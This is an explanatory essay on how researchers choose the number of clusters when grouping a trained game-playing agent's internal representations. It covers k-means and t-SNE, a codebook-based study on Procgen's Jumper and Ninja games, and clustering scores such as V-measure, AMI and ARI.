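# Choosing the number of clusters when interpreting an agent's internal representations

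## Why does someone have to choose the number of clusters?

Clustering sorts data points into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble other points. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied it to the internal states of trained artificial agents to find out what those agents have learned. An algorithm does the sorting, but in the most common methods a person first has to choose the number of groups, and that choice shapes much of what they conclude about the agent.

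In this field, an agent is a trained system that observes a situation and chooses actions step by step. The standard example is a neural network that plays an Atari video game. At each step it receives the last few frames of the screen and picks a joystick move. The learned rule it uses to pick a move from the frames is its policy. The network has several layers of artificial neurons between the frames and the move, and each neuron outputs a single number. The list of numbers in one layer at one moment of play is the agent's representation of its situation. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented an Atari player called the deep Q-network (DQN), whose last hidden layer holds 512 such numbers. The network uses them to compute a value for each possible move, which is an estimate of the reward still to come.

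A person can't tell from a list of 512 numbers that the submarine in the game is short of oxygen. A typical recording from one agent contains 120,000 game states, each represented by such a list, or about 61 million numbers in total. The states have no labels, because the game emulator supplies pixels, moves and scores but doesn't record whether the player was dodging an enemy or refuelling. Researchers therefore assume that situations the agent handles alike have representations that lie close together. If they are right, an algorithm can gather the 120,000 states into perhaps twenty groups, which a person can look through in an afternoon.

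### From recorded play to described groups

The procedure varies little from study to study. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, wrote it down as a recipe that starts with training the agent and ends with a diagram of its behaviour. In its general form it goes like this:

1. Let the trained agent play, with a small share of random moves, and record every state it visits in order.
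2. For each state, save the activations (the outputs of the neurons) in one layer, usually the last hidden one.
3. Compress each list of activations to a few numbers, often two, so that every state becomes a point on a map.
4. Run a clustering algorithm on the points.
5. Look at examples from each cluster, such as single frames, short clips or the average of all its frames.
6. Write a description of each cluster in words, such as "digging a tunnel on the left".

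Step 3 compresses the representations into a flat map because people cannot see a space of 512 dimensions and because distances in very high-dimensional spaces are a poor guide for clustering. The usual tool is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding). It converts the distances between representations into similarities, scatters the same points over a plane, and moves them until their similarities on the plane match the original ones as closely as possible. It measures similarity on the plane with a heavy-tailed curve, which leaves room between moderately distant points and keeps the groups from crowding into the middle. UMAP, a newer method for the same task, starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours.

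In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) found that the t-SNE map of the same agent changed drastically when they changed the random seed or removed half of the states. t-SNE also split states that formed one cluster under their own method into many small islands, because it mostly preserves local neighbourhoods. Someone who counts islands to get the number of clusters is therefore partly counting artifacts of the t-SNE mapping.

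### Why k-means cannot supply the number

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. It represents each cluster by one point, the centre, and the aim is to place K centres so that every data point lies near one of them. Write $x_i$ for the representation of state $i$ (or its compressed version), $n$ for the number of states and $\mu_j$ for the centre of cluster $j$. The best achievable value of the objective, for a given K, is

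$$J(K)=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j}\ \lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2 .$$

K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. The algorithm starts with K provisional centres, often chosen at random, then repeatedly assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points. Reassigning points to nearer centres can't raise the total, and neither can moving the centres, because the mean is the position with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of points. The algorithm eventually settles on a result, but this may not be the best arrangement overall, so researchers usually run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest total.

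K stays fixed throughout. We can't choose it by trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest total, because adding a centre never has to raise the total. Suppose we have the best possible placement of K centres and add one more anywhere. Each point can keep its old centre or switch to the new one if that is nearer, so no point's distance grows and $J(K+1)\le J(K)$. Once every data point has its own centre, all the distances are zero and $J(n)=0$. With 120,000 states, the lowest total is therefore reached by putting each state in its own cluster, which tells us nothing about how the states group together.

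Six points on a line make this concrete. Put them at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. For K from 1 to 6 the lowest totals are 154, 4, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Anyone who looks at the points will say that there are two groups, and the plunge from 154 to 4 agrees. But that is a judgement about the shape of the sequence, and it comes from outside the objective, in which 2.5 beats 4 and 0 beats everything. (And six points on a line with a wide gap in the middle are about as easy as clustering gets.)

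Hierarchical clustering postpones the choice. In the form that uses Ward's rule, which Joe Ward published in 1963, every point starts as its own cluster. At each round the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $|A|$ and $|B|$ members that cost is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 ,$$

so two small clusters merge cheaply and two large, distant ones do so at great expense. With the six points above, the merges cost 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and finally 150. The output is a tree that contains a clustering for every K from $n$ down to 1, each nested inside the next. That is a real advantage, since a researcher can move up and down the tree without starting again. To get a list of clusters to describe, however, the researcher still has to cut the tree at some height, and the height fixes K.

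A codebook builds the number of clusters into a neural network as a learned list of K reference points. Each representation's cluster is the index of the nearest point. During training, each point moves toward the representations assigned to it, much as k-means centres do when the algorithm updates them batch by batch. Zhang and colleagues trained a codebook together with the policy of a game-playing agent, so they needed no separate clustering run afterward. The researcher still has to choose K, and has to do so before there is a trained agent to examine.

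### How the first studies settled on a number

Mnih and colleagues applied t-SNE to the activations of their Atari agent. By the time *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* appeared in 2018, research on such agents often included a t-SNE plot. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor were the first to build a whole method of interpretation on these maps, in *Graying the black box* (2016). They trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded 120,000 states for their maps. They listed five steps in their method, the last of which was "Analyze manually."

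The researchers wrote code to extract features from each game, such as the position of the ball, the number of missing bricks or the oxygen level, and coloured the map by them. They could click on a point to see its frame and step forward and backward through the play. Then they marked and numbered regions of the map by hand. They marked nine in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, they marked eleven and left some areas unnumbered. They gave no rule for how many regions to mark; the number came from their inspection of the map. This inspection revealed nontrivial structure, including a separate Breakout region for states that result from an emulator bug, which lets the ball slip through a tunnel not yet fully dug.

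The same three researchers, Ben Zrihem and colleagues, called this kind of reading tedious and said it depended on an experienced eye. They replaced it with a variant of k-means, which they ran on each state's two map coordinates and the agent's value estimate. They set K to 20 for both Breakout and Pacman without giving a reason.

An expanded version of *Graying the black box*, by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), goes further and does include a selection procedure. It builds one candidate model for each combination of settings, with K running from 15 to 25, and ranks the candidates on four scores:

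- the k-means total;
- how often the agent crosses between clusters, relative to how often it stays inside one;
- how unpredictable the next cluster is;
- how well a simplified model, which knows only the clusters and the moves between them, reproduces the agent's value estimates.

The chosen candidate is the first to appear near the top of all four rankings. The scores partly conflict, which makes a compromise possible. More clusters lower the k-means total, as shown above, but fewer clusters tend to produce fewer crossings, because merging two clusters turns every crossing between them into a step within one cluster.

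This method is more careful than most later ones, but the range from 15 to 25 did not come from any score. Zahavy and colleagues explain that larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple, so they used the four scores only to choose a number within that range. As a check, they compared the winning model with 10,000 models built on random clusters, none of which scored better. This is good evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary, but no evidence that 18, say, is a better number than 9 or 40. In fact, they found the automatic clusters for Breakout, of which there must have been at least 15, consistent with the nine they had marked by hand.

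### Two ways to get it wrong

Even if nine and fifteen can both be right, the number matters because a clustering can have too few groups or too many. For example, software might sort a household's bank payments into groups by similarity. With three groups, one would hold the weekly groceries, a new boiler and holiday flights, and the only accurate label for it would be "spending". With sixty, the groceries alone would fill a dozen groups that differ by a few pounds or by the day of the week, and nobody could say what distinguishes one from the next.

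The catch-all group is a mixed cluster, meaning it holds two or more behaviours that a person would describe separately. The scattered groceries are an example of fragmentation, where one behaviour is split over several clusters that a person cannot tell apart or describe separately. In their survey *Interpretable Clustering*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ask that each cluster carry distinct information and that an explanation fit only one cluster. Fragmentation breaks that rule because the same description fits all the pieces.

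Early work on Atari agents shows signs of clusters that mix distinct situations. Among the twenty Breakout clusters of Ben Zrihem and colleagues, cluster 10 led mainly to one other cluster and showed a well-defined skill, carving the left tunnel. Clusters 6 and 16 led to many others, and their average frames were confusing. Zahavy and colleagues point out that when a cluster mixes situations, an agent that follows a nearly fixed rule will appear to pick between skills at random.

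A larger K can separate two behaviors only if the representation already distinguishes them. In a small maze that Zahavy and colleagues used as an illustration, an agent walks to a ball and back along overlapping routes. Clustering the agent's coordinates groups the way out with the way home, and a larger K could not separate them because the two share the same coordinates. The clusters matched the two skills only after the researchers changed the input so that positions after reaching the ball landed in a different part of the space.

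Not every split is fragmentation. Three of the nine hand-marked regions in Breakout show the agent digging its tunnel. The ball is heading for the tunnel in the first, is on the right of the screen in the second, and is bouncing back after hitting bricks in the third. Zahavy and colleagues read all three as a single skill, but a viewer can still tell them apart. Someone who wants to know how the agent aims would need them separate, while one cluster labelled "digs a tunnel" would be better for someone who wants its overall strategy. Dividing the first region again by a few pixels of paddle position would help neither reader.

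## What happened when one agent was analysed with 4, 8 and 12 clusters?

Zhang and colleagues, whose codebook was described above, tried 4, 8 and 12 clusters on the same game, whereas the early Atari studies settled on one number. With 4 clusters, every cluster needed more than one description. With 12, they found the clusters too fragmented to describe coherently. They chose 8 by hand because they wanted each cluster to have a single meaning.

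### How the clusters form during training

The games come from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates new levels as the agent plays. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to Atari because Atari scenes hardly change. In Breakout the wall and the paddle always look alike, so two states in which the agent is doing the same thing also share most of their pixels, and a cluster may reflect nothing deeper than the picture. Procgen varies the layout and the scenery. If states from many different levels land in one cluster because the agent is about to finish, the shared background can't be the reason. (The object it is about to touch is still on the screen in all of them, so the worry shrinks but doesn't vanish.)

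Zhang and colleagues published code for four of the games, two of which, Jumper and Ninja, are relevant here. In Jumper, a rabbit walks and jumps around a cave-like level until it finds a carrot. In Ninja, the player crosses narrow ledges to reach a mushroom at the right-hand end.

At every step of play, the network does the following:

1. Its first layers, the feature extractor, turn the screen into a representation.
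2. A small additional network maps the representation to two numbers, which are a point on a plane.
3. The codebook, whose K entries lie on the same plane, supplies the index of the state's cluster.
4. The network combines the index with the full representation from step 1.
5. The last layers turn the combination into a move.

The basic training method is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy in small steps toward moves that brought more reward than expected. Steps 2 and 3 add two losses, which are quantities that training minimises.

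The first loss keeps the map faithful. Write $f_i$ for the representation of state $i$ and $z_i$ for its point on the plane. Let $p_{ij}$ be a similarity that is high when $f_i$ and $f_j$ lie close together, and $q_{ij}$ the corresponding similarity for $z_i$ and $z_j$. These fill two tables, $P$ and $Q$, and the loss measures how far the tables disagree:

$$L_{\text{map}}=D(P,Q).$$

t-SNE minimises a loss of the same general kind. Its $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, which is zero when the two tables match and becomes large when similar states end up far apart on the map.

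t-SNE has to compute a new map for each new set of states. Zhang and colleagues instead train a network to do the mapping. Once trained, it sends a given state to the same spot whatever other states are on the map, so removing half the states leaves the rest where they were. This largely explains why, on their slides, the new map stayed stable when they halved the sample or changed the random seed. The stability is convenient for anyone reading the map, but it is not evidence that a retrained agent would produce the same clusters, because retraining also produces a new mapping network.

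The second loss places the codebook entries $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

$$L_{\text{code}}=\sum_i \min_j\ \lVert z_i-e_j\rVert^2 .$$

This is the k-means total from the previous section, with codebook entries as the centres and points on the map as the data. Zhang and colleagues show that training the codebook amounts to online k-means, a version of the algorithm that updates the centres as data arrive. To see why, take a single state at $z$ whose nearest entry is $e$. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to $e$ is $-2(z-e)$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

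$$e \leftarrow e+2\eta\,(z-e).$$

The entry moves a fraction $2\eta$ of the way toward the point, and the other entries don't change. If the fraction is $1/c$ for the $c$-th point to join a cluster, the entry is always the mean of its points so far. For example, if an entry at 2 is the mean of three points and a fourth point at 6 joins, the entry moves a quarter of the way there, to 3, which is the mean of all four. A constant fraction gives recent points more weight than old ones, which suits an agent whose representations keep changing while it learns to play.

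Early in training, the representations carry little information about the game, so the cluster index is close to noise and a policy that relied on it in step 4 would learn badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a control factor that keeps the clusters' influence small at first and raises it as learning progresses.

The user has to choose K. In the published code it is a setting, and the example command for Ninja sets it to 8. The codebook loss doesn't determine K because, like the k-means total, it never favours fewer clusters.

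Each value of K needs its own training run of 25 million time steps, according to the code's instructions. Comparing 4, 8 and 12 clusters therefore means comparing three separately trained agents with the same design, rather than clustering one trained network in three ways. Two training runs can produce somewhat different representations even with the same K, so some of the difference between the sets of labels may come from the runs rather than from K.

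### Jumper with too few clusters and with too many

Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on Jumper. At K = 4, they needed four descriptions for one cluster, three for another and two for each of the remaining two. Someone who sees the agent enter the cluster with four descriptions knows only that it is doing one of four things, and has to check the video to find out which.

With K = 4, all four clusters mix different behaviours, as expected with so few clusters. More surprisingly, "touching the carrot" appears in three of the four, although a single behaviour should be least likely to split across clusters at the smallest K.

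It is tempting to picture K as a dial with mixing at the low end and fragmentation at the high end. A small example shows why that picture fails. Put eight points on a line, at 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11, and suppose that they come from three behaviours: A at 0 and 1, B from 4 to 7, and C at 10 and 11. The best k-means solutions are these:

| K | Lowest total | Clusters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
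| 2 | 34 | 0, 1, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 10, 11 | both clusters mixed, B split |
| 3 | 6 | 0, 1 / 4, 5, 6, 7 / 10, 11 | one behaviour per cluster |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 1 / 4, 5 / 6, 7 / 10, 11 | no cluster mixed, B split |

With two clusters, k-means gets the lowest total, 34, by splitting B through the middle. Keeping B whole would mean grouping it with A or C, which would raise the total to about 39. K = 2 therefore causes both fragmentation and mixing. A third cluster fixes both faults, and a fourth brings back fragmentation without mixing. Raising K can reunite a split behaviour because k-means places borders where they reduce distances, and with too few centres the best place for a border may be inside a behaviour.

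Something like this may have happened to the carrot. The agent can reach it by dropping from above, jumping up or walking along a ledge, so the states in which it touches the carrot may lie near several behaviours on the map. An analysis with only four clusters could easily group each of them with its neighbours. This is a guess, but anyone with the trained agent could check it by marking those states on the map.

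The eleven descriptions also give a rough idea of how many behaviours there were to find. If the three carrot entries mean the same thing, the list contains at most nine different behaviours. If there are nine, some clusters must mix behaviours at both K = 4 and K = 8. Some of the Jumper labels at K = 8 do contain the word "or", as expected if some clusters are mixed.

Zhang and colleagues report that the clusters at K = 12 were too fragmented for coherent descriptions, but they give no table of attempted labels or score to support this. Readers therefore can't check the fragmentation the way they can check the mixing at K = 4.

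The claim is plausible, because twelve clusters can't each have their own behaviour if a person can distinguish only nine. However, the nine come from labels written at K = 4, when nobody had reason to look for finer distinctions, and the three stages of tunnel-digging in Breakout show that a finer split can make sense to a viewer. A person may be unable to describe a cluster because it is an arbitrary slice of a larger behaviour, which is the kind of fragmentation that matters for choosing K. But the cluster may instead differ from its neighbours in something that is hard to see in a video clip, such as the reward the network predicts. In that case, the agent makes a distinction that the person has missed, and a smaller K would hide it.

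The test covers only one game and three cluster counts, so it gives some reason to prefer 8 clusters to 4, a weaker reason to prefer 8 to 12, and no information about 6 or 10.

### The eight clusters in Ninja

Eight was supposed to give each cluster one meaning. The list of Ninja clusters that Zhang and colleagues published with their code lets us see how close it came. In slightly shortened form:

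| Cluster | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks across the first platform, then makes a high jump to a higher ledge |
| 1 | Makes small jumps in the middle of the scene |
| 2 | Either walks from the far left to the place where cluster 0 begins, or, if there is no higher ledge to reach, crosses the first platform and gets ready to jump to the next one |
| 3 | Walks along a ledge and gets ready to jump to a higher one |
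| 4 | Has made a high jump, and the ledge below is out of view |
| 5 | Walks along a ledge and gets ready to jump to one at the same height or lower |
| 6 | Makes a high jump with the ledge below still in view |
| 7 | Moves to the right edge and touches the mushroom |

Most of these labels are good. A new viewer could watch a clip and say with some confidence whether it belonged to cluster 1 or 7. Clusters 3 and 5 separate two situations that look alike but require different jumps, which is the kind of thing we hope to learn from an agent's representations.

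Cluster 2 is still mixed, and Zhang and colleagues give two interpretations of it. Both describe behaviour near the start of the level, which may be why they share a cluster. The first also depends on cluster 0, because it describes the agent walking to where that cluster starts. Behaviour that makes sense only as the lead-in to another cluster is close to what fragmentation means. The second interpretation resembles cluster 5, since in both the agent walks along a surface and prepares for a jump that doesn't go up. The main difference is that the behaviour in cluster 2 happens on the first platform, while the behaviour in cluster 5 happens later.

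Clusters 4 and 6 both contain high jumps, but they differ in whether the ledge below is on the screen. Perhaps the agent handles the two cases differently because it can't aim at a landing place it can't see. Or perhaps the two representations differ mainly because the pictures do, which is the complaint Zhang and colleagues made about Atari. We can't tell which from the labels, so it would help to know whether the agent chooses different moves in the two clusters when the rest of the scene is similar.

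The number of behaviours in the list also depends on how strictly the reader separates them. Cluster 5 counts as having one description although it covers ledges "at the same height or lower". Cluster 0 contains a walk and a jump, but counts as one because they come in sequence. A stricter reader could find eleven or twelve behaviours, while one who accepted "high jump" for both clusters 4 and 6 could find fewer than nine. The counts of four, three, two and two in Jumper depend on the same kind of judgement. They probably do indicate heavy mixing, but the difference between two and three descriptions is too subjective to treat as a measurement.

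A ninth cluster might have separated the meanings mixed in cluster 2, but the codebook loss depends only on distances, so the extra entry could just as well have split a large cluster that already had a clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues built a viewer for finding finer structure without retraining. A person moves a pointer over the map to see the game frame behind each point, and in Ninja this revealed sub-clusters inside the clusters. A researcher can use the viewer to check by eye whether the two meanings of a mixed cluster occupy separate areas. If they do, labelling each area separately would be enough, and K could stay at 8.

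### Why neither the game score nor the map could pick the number

Zhang and colleagues report that varying the number of codebook entries did not degrade performance, and that their agents scored about as well as agents trained with PPO alone. The scores therefore don't give an objective way to choose K. They might have, because the agent uses the cluster index when it chooses a move. If agents with eight clusters had played better than agents with four or twelve, one could have argued that eight matched the real structure of the task.

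Adding the module to make an agent interpretable hardly worsens its play, as one would expect from the design. The cluster index is computed from the representation, which the last layers also receive, so the index gives them no new information. If it gets in the way, training can reduce its weight. Reward would be higher for a particular K only if that grouping made learning easier, and there is no sign of that here.

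The map was no more help in choosing K. The clusters looked well separated at each value tested, so separation alone doesn't show that the algorithm has found the one true number of groups. The separation may come partly from training, because the mapping and clustering losses normally act on the feature extractor too and can change the representations themselves in ways that make the groups tidier.

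If the module shapes the representations, the clusters may reflect the module more than what an agent learns from playing. Zhang and colleagues tested this by placing a stop-gradient between the feature extractor and the clustering module. A stop-gradient passes numbers forward through a network as usual but blocks the corrections that would flow back during training, so the module could use the representations but not shape them. The clusters still appeared, but with blurrier borders.

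So learning to play seems to produce the grouping, and the module sharpens it. This is the study's best evidence that the clusters reflect something about the agent, but it supports the existence of groups much more than any particular number of them. A codebook with K entries divides any cloud of points into at most K parts. Where the borders between clusters are blurry, many states lie near a border. Those states are the most likely to switch clusters after a small change in the codebook, so a description that depends on them will be fragile.

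The stop-gradient also suggests a better version of the Jumper comparison. One could train a single agent without letting any codebook influence its representations, then cluster the same recorded states with K set to 4, 8 and 12. Any change in the descriptions would come from the clustering rather than from differences between three trained networks.

### One explanation per cluster

With reward and appearance ruled out, the choice of eight rests on Zhang and colleagues' standard that a cluster should have one explanation. The practical case for this standard is strong. If every index has a single meaning, a person can follow a whole episode as a short list of labels: walks along a ledge, jumps high, lands, touches the mushroom. If a cluster has four explanations, the person can't tell from its label which one applies each time the agent enters it. Such a cluster can also hide a change in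 behaviour, because an agent that stops doing one of the four things and does more of another may still produce the same sequence of indices.

The trouble is that the standard doesn't determine a number. Taken literally, it would allow K = 1, with the single explanation "plays Jumper". That label is true of every state, and useless. To rule it out, we have to say how much detail an explanation should contain, and this brings back the choice that the standard was meant to settle. As with the tunnel in Breakout, the right amount depends on the question: clusters 4 and 6 in Ninja are worth separating only for someone who cares whether the agent can see its landing place. Zhang and colleagues wrote the descriptions and also judged which K gave satisfactory ones, so the level of detail was theirs. (They did ask 15 people to rate clusters and descriptions, which bears on whether others accept the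 labels.)

The researchers don't present eight clusters as right for every task, and they call for a K that adapts to the task's complexity. Jumper and Ninja are both games about jumping between platforms to reach a target, so it isn't very surprising that the same number worked tolerably in both. A game with enemies, tools and several goals would presumably need more clusters. But an adaptive method needs a computable quantity that changes when K is wrong, and game score and visible separation both stayed much the same from 4 to 12 clusters. How well a person could describe the clusters did change, but in this study the researchers assessed that only by their own judgement.

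## How can mixed meanings and fragmentation be measured?

To measure mixing and fragmentation, we need something to compare the clusters with. Suppose for now that someone has correctly labelled every recorded state with the behaviour it belongs to. Each state then has two labels, its behaviour and its cluster.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed one score for mixing, one for fragmentation, and a way to combine them. They worked on text and speech, but the scores need only the two lists of labels and so apply equally well to an agent.

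### Entropy as a number of questions

Both scores rest on entropy, which measures uncertainty. Suppose an agent has four behaviours, A to D, and spends a quarter of its time on each. Someone picks a recorded state at random, and we have to find out its behaviour by asking yes-or-no questions. Two questions always suffice: "Is it A or B?" and then one more to decide within the pair. No other scheme needs fewer on average, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the agent spent nearly all its time on A, we could usually guess right without asking, and the entropy would be close to zero. In general, if behaviour $b$ takes up a share $p_b$ of the states,

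$$H(\text{behaviour})=-\sum_b p_b\log_2 p_b .$$

Now suppose we learn the state's cluster before we start asking. The remaining uncertainty about its behaviour, averaged over all states, is the conditional entropy $H(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{cluster})$. This is zero if every cluster contains a single behaviour, and equals $H(\text{behaviour})$ if the clusters are independent of the behaviours. We can also measure how uncertain we are about the cluster once we know the behaviour, which is $H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{behaviour})$.

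### Homogeneity, completeness and V

Homogeneity and completeness express these leftovers as shares of the original uncertainty, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better:

$$h=1-\frac{H(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{cluster})}{H(\text{behaviour})},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{behaviour})}{H(\text{cluster})}.$$

Homogeneity $h$ is 1 when no cluster mixes behaviours, and completeness $c$ is 1 when no behaviour is spread over several clusters. The V-measure is their harmonic mean, $V=2hc/(h+c)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. If there is more than one behaviour, putting every state into one cluster gives perfect completeness but zero homogeneity, so $V$ is zero.

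Take the agent with four behaviours and record 20 states of each. Here are three ways to cluster the 80 states:

| Clustering | Cluster sizes | Homogeneity | Completeness | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged: A with B, C with D | 40, 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Halved: every behaviour cut in two | eight of 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Uneven: A with B, C whole, D cut in two | 40, 20, 10, 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

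In the merged clustering, knowing the cluster narrows the behaviour down to two. One of the two yes/no questions needed to identify the behaviour remains, so homogeneity is 1 − 1/2. In the halved clustering, knowing the cluster identifies the behaviour. Identifying one of the eight equal clusters takes three questions, and one of them (which half?) remains when the behaviour is known, so completeness is 1 − 1/3.

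The uneven clustering both mixes meanings and fragments one. Half of its states lie in the cluster that mixes A and B, and each of those needs one more question to determine its meaning, for an average of 0.5 out of 2. Only D, which makes up a quarter of the states, is split between clusters and lowers completeness. The remaining uncertainty about which cluster a state belongs to, once its meaning is known, therefore averages 0.25 out of a cluster entropy of 1.75.

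The uneven clustering has the right K, four clusters for four behaviours, but it gets exactly the same score as the halved clustering, which has twice as many clusters as it should. Finding the right number of clusters doesn't guarantee the right borders. The equal scores also don't reflect a practical difference. A person who looks through the halved clustering can give two clusters the same description and lose nothing, but relabelling can't fix the uneven clustering, because the states of A and B have the same index.

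Rosenberg and Hirschberg provide a weighted version for people who mind one failure more than the other:

$$V_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta)\,h\,c}{\beta h+c}.$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to completeness, and a $\beta$ below 1 gives more weight to homogeneity. With $\beta=0.5$, the halved clustering scores 0.86 and the uneven one 0.78. With $\beta=2$, the halved clustering scores 0.75 and the uneven one 0.82. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse the researcher thinks mixing is than fragmentation, which no formula can determine. Reporting $h$ and $c$ separately is usually more informative. A homogeneity of 1 with low completeness means that the clusters are finer than the labels, and a completeness of 1 with low homogeneity means that they are coarser. If both scores are below 1, some borders are in the wrong place.

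### What happens when a cluster splits

Splitting a cluster can never lower homogeneity. Knowing which of the new, smaller clusters a state is in also tells you which old cluster it came from, so on average your uncertainty about the behaviour can't increase. $H(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{cluster})$ therefore stays the same or falls. The denominator, $H(\text{behaviour})$, doesn't depend on the clusters, so $h$ stays the same or rises.

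Merging two clusters never makes fragmentation worse as measured by $H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{behaviour})$, which stays the same or falls because there is less to find out about a state's cluster. Completeness usually stays the same or rises too, but it can fall slightly because its denominator, $H(\text{cluster})$, also falls, sometimes proportionally faster. For example, when A, B and C are whole and D is cut in two, completeness is 0.89. Merging A with B, which gives the uneven clustering, lowers it to 0.86. No behaviour is more scattered than before, but the cut through D accounts for a larger share of a smaller total. The exact trade-off is therefore between the two conditional entropies: splitting never raises $H(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{cluster})$, and merging never raises $H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{behaviour})$.

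The same reasoning explains why purity, an older and simpler score, is a poor guide to K. Purity is the share of states that belong to the most common behaviour in their cluster. It is 0.5 for the merged clustering, 0.75 for the uneven one and 1 for the halved one. Splitting a cluster can't lower purity, because the most common behaviour in each part covers at least as many of that part's states as the original cluster's most common behaviour does. Purity always reaches 1 by the time every state has its own cluster, the same useless optimum as the k-means total. As Rosenberg and Hirschberg point out, purity doesn't measure completeness, so it doesn't penalize splitting a behaviour across clusters.

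### Correcting for chance

V penalizes fragmentation through completeness, but not strongly enough. If each of the 80 states gets its own cluster, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.32, so V is 0.48. If all the states share one cluster, V is 0, although neither clustering tells us anything about the agent.

The cause is easier to see if we rewrite V with the mutual information $I=H(\text{behaviour})-H(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{cluster})$, which is the uncertainty about the behaviour that the cluster removes. It is symmetric, so it is also the uncertainty about the cluster that the behaviour removes. Then $h=I/H(\text{behaviour})$, $c=I/H(\text{cluster})$, and

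$$V=\frac{2I}{H(\text{behaviour})+H(\text{cluster})}.$$

This is the usual form of normalised mutual information. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, criticise it because $I$ takes its largest possible value when every object has its own group, whatever the true groups are. Dividing by $H(\text{cluster})$ penalises such clusterings, but they regard this as a lucky side effect that only partly corrects the problem.

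They also show that the bias can change a conclusion. They generated networks with known communities and ranked community-finding algorithms by how well they recovered those communities. Over much of the range where the communities were harder to find, the traditional score was highest for an algorithm setting that found far too many. A corrected score, which also penalizes the information in the table that matches clusters to true groups, was highest for a setting that found fewer. Dividing $I$ by the entropy of the true labels alone, which amounts to homogeneity, did even worse than the traditional score.

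Even random clusters can score above zero. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters and compared them with a fixed "true" clustering. The average normalised mutual information rose with the number of clusters, most visibly when there were few points per cluster. A demonstration from the software library scikit-learn, *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, shows that V rises in the same way and warns against comparing unadjusted scores across different numbers of clusters.

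The remedy is to subtract what luck would earn:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{expected score}}.$$

A score can be adjusted for chance so that a perfect match still gets 1 and a random clustering gets 0 on average. The adjustment uses the expected score, which is the average over random clusterings with the same cluster sizes. Vinh and colleagues applied it to mutual information, which gives the adjusted mutual information (AMI). The Rand index is the share of pairs of states on which the clusters and the labels agree, meaning that both put the two states together or both keep them apart. Hubert and Arabie introduced its adjusted version, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), in 1985.

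The 80 states form 3,160 pairs. The halved clustering separates 400 pairs that belong together and makes no other mistakes. The uneven one separates 100 and wrongly joins another 400. The adjustment reverses their order:

| Clustering | Rand index | Expected by chance | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Halved | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Uneven | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

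Small clusters separate most pairs, and most pairs belong apart, so even a random clustering with eight small clusters agrees with the labels on 70% of pairs. Once we subtract this chance agreement, the uneven clustering scores slightly higher. (These figures use the version of AMI that takes the average of the two entropies as the maximum.) The adjustment removes an unfair advantage of large K, but the mixed cluster remains just as hard to describe, so someone who needs one meaning per cluster could still reasonably prefer the halved clustering.

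*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unequal and some are small. AMI gives more credit for pure clusters, which matters when a small group could easily be merged into a large one. Agents often spend much more time on some behaviours than on others. A Ninja player, for example, spends most of an episode walking and jumping and only a moment touching the mushroom. AMI therefore looks like the better default.

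The correction for chance matters more when fewer states are labelled. With nine equal behaviours and twenty equal clusters, random assignment would give a V of about 0.06 on 500 states, but less than 0.001 on the 120,000 states of a typical Atari recording. Anyone labelling by hand is unlikely to label 120,000 states, so the small sample is the relevant one in practice. Shuffling states one by one also sets too low a baseline for recorded play, because neighbouring frames usually show the same behaviour. Cutting the recording into twenty arbitrary stretches would beat that baseline without using the agent's representations at all.

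### Seven and twenty clusters of handwritten digits

Images of handwritten digits have undisputed labels, so mixed meanings and fragmentation are easier to see in them than in a game. Kilinc and Uysal (2018), in *Learning Latent Representations in Neural Networks for Clustering through Pseudo Supervision*, trained a network to recognise how they had rotated or flipped such images, without telling it which digit each one showed. They then ran k-means on the network's representations with K = 10. Matching each cluster to one digit correctly labelled about 98% of the test images.

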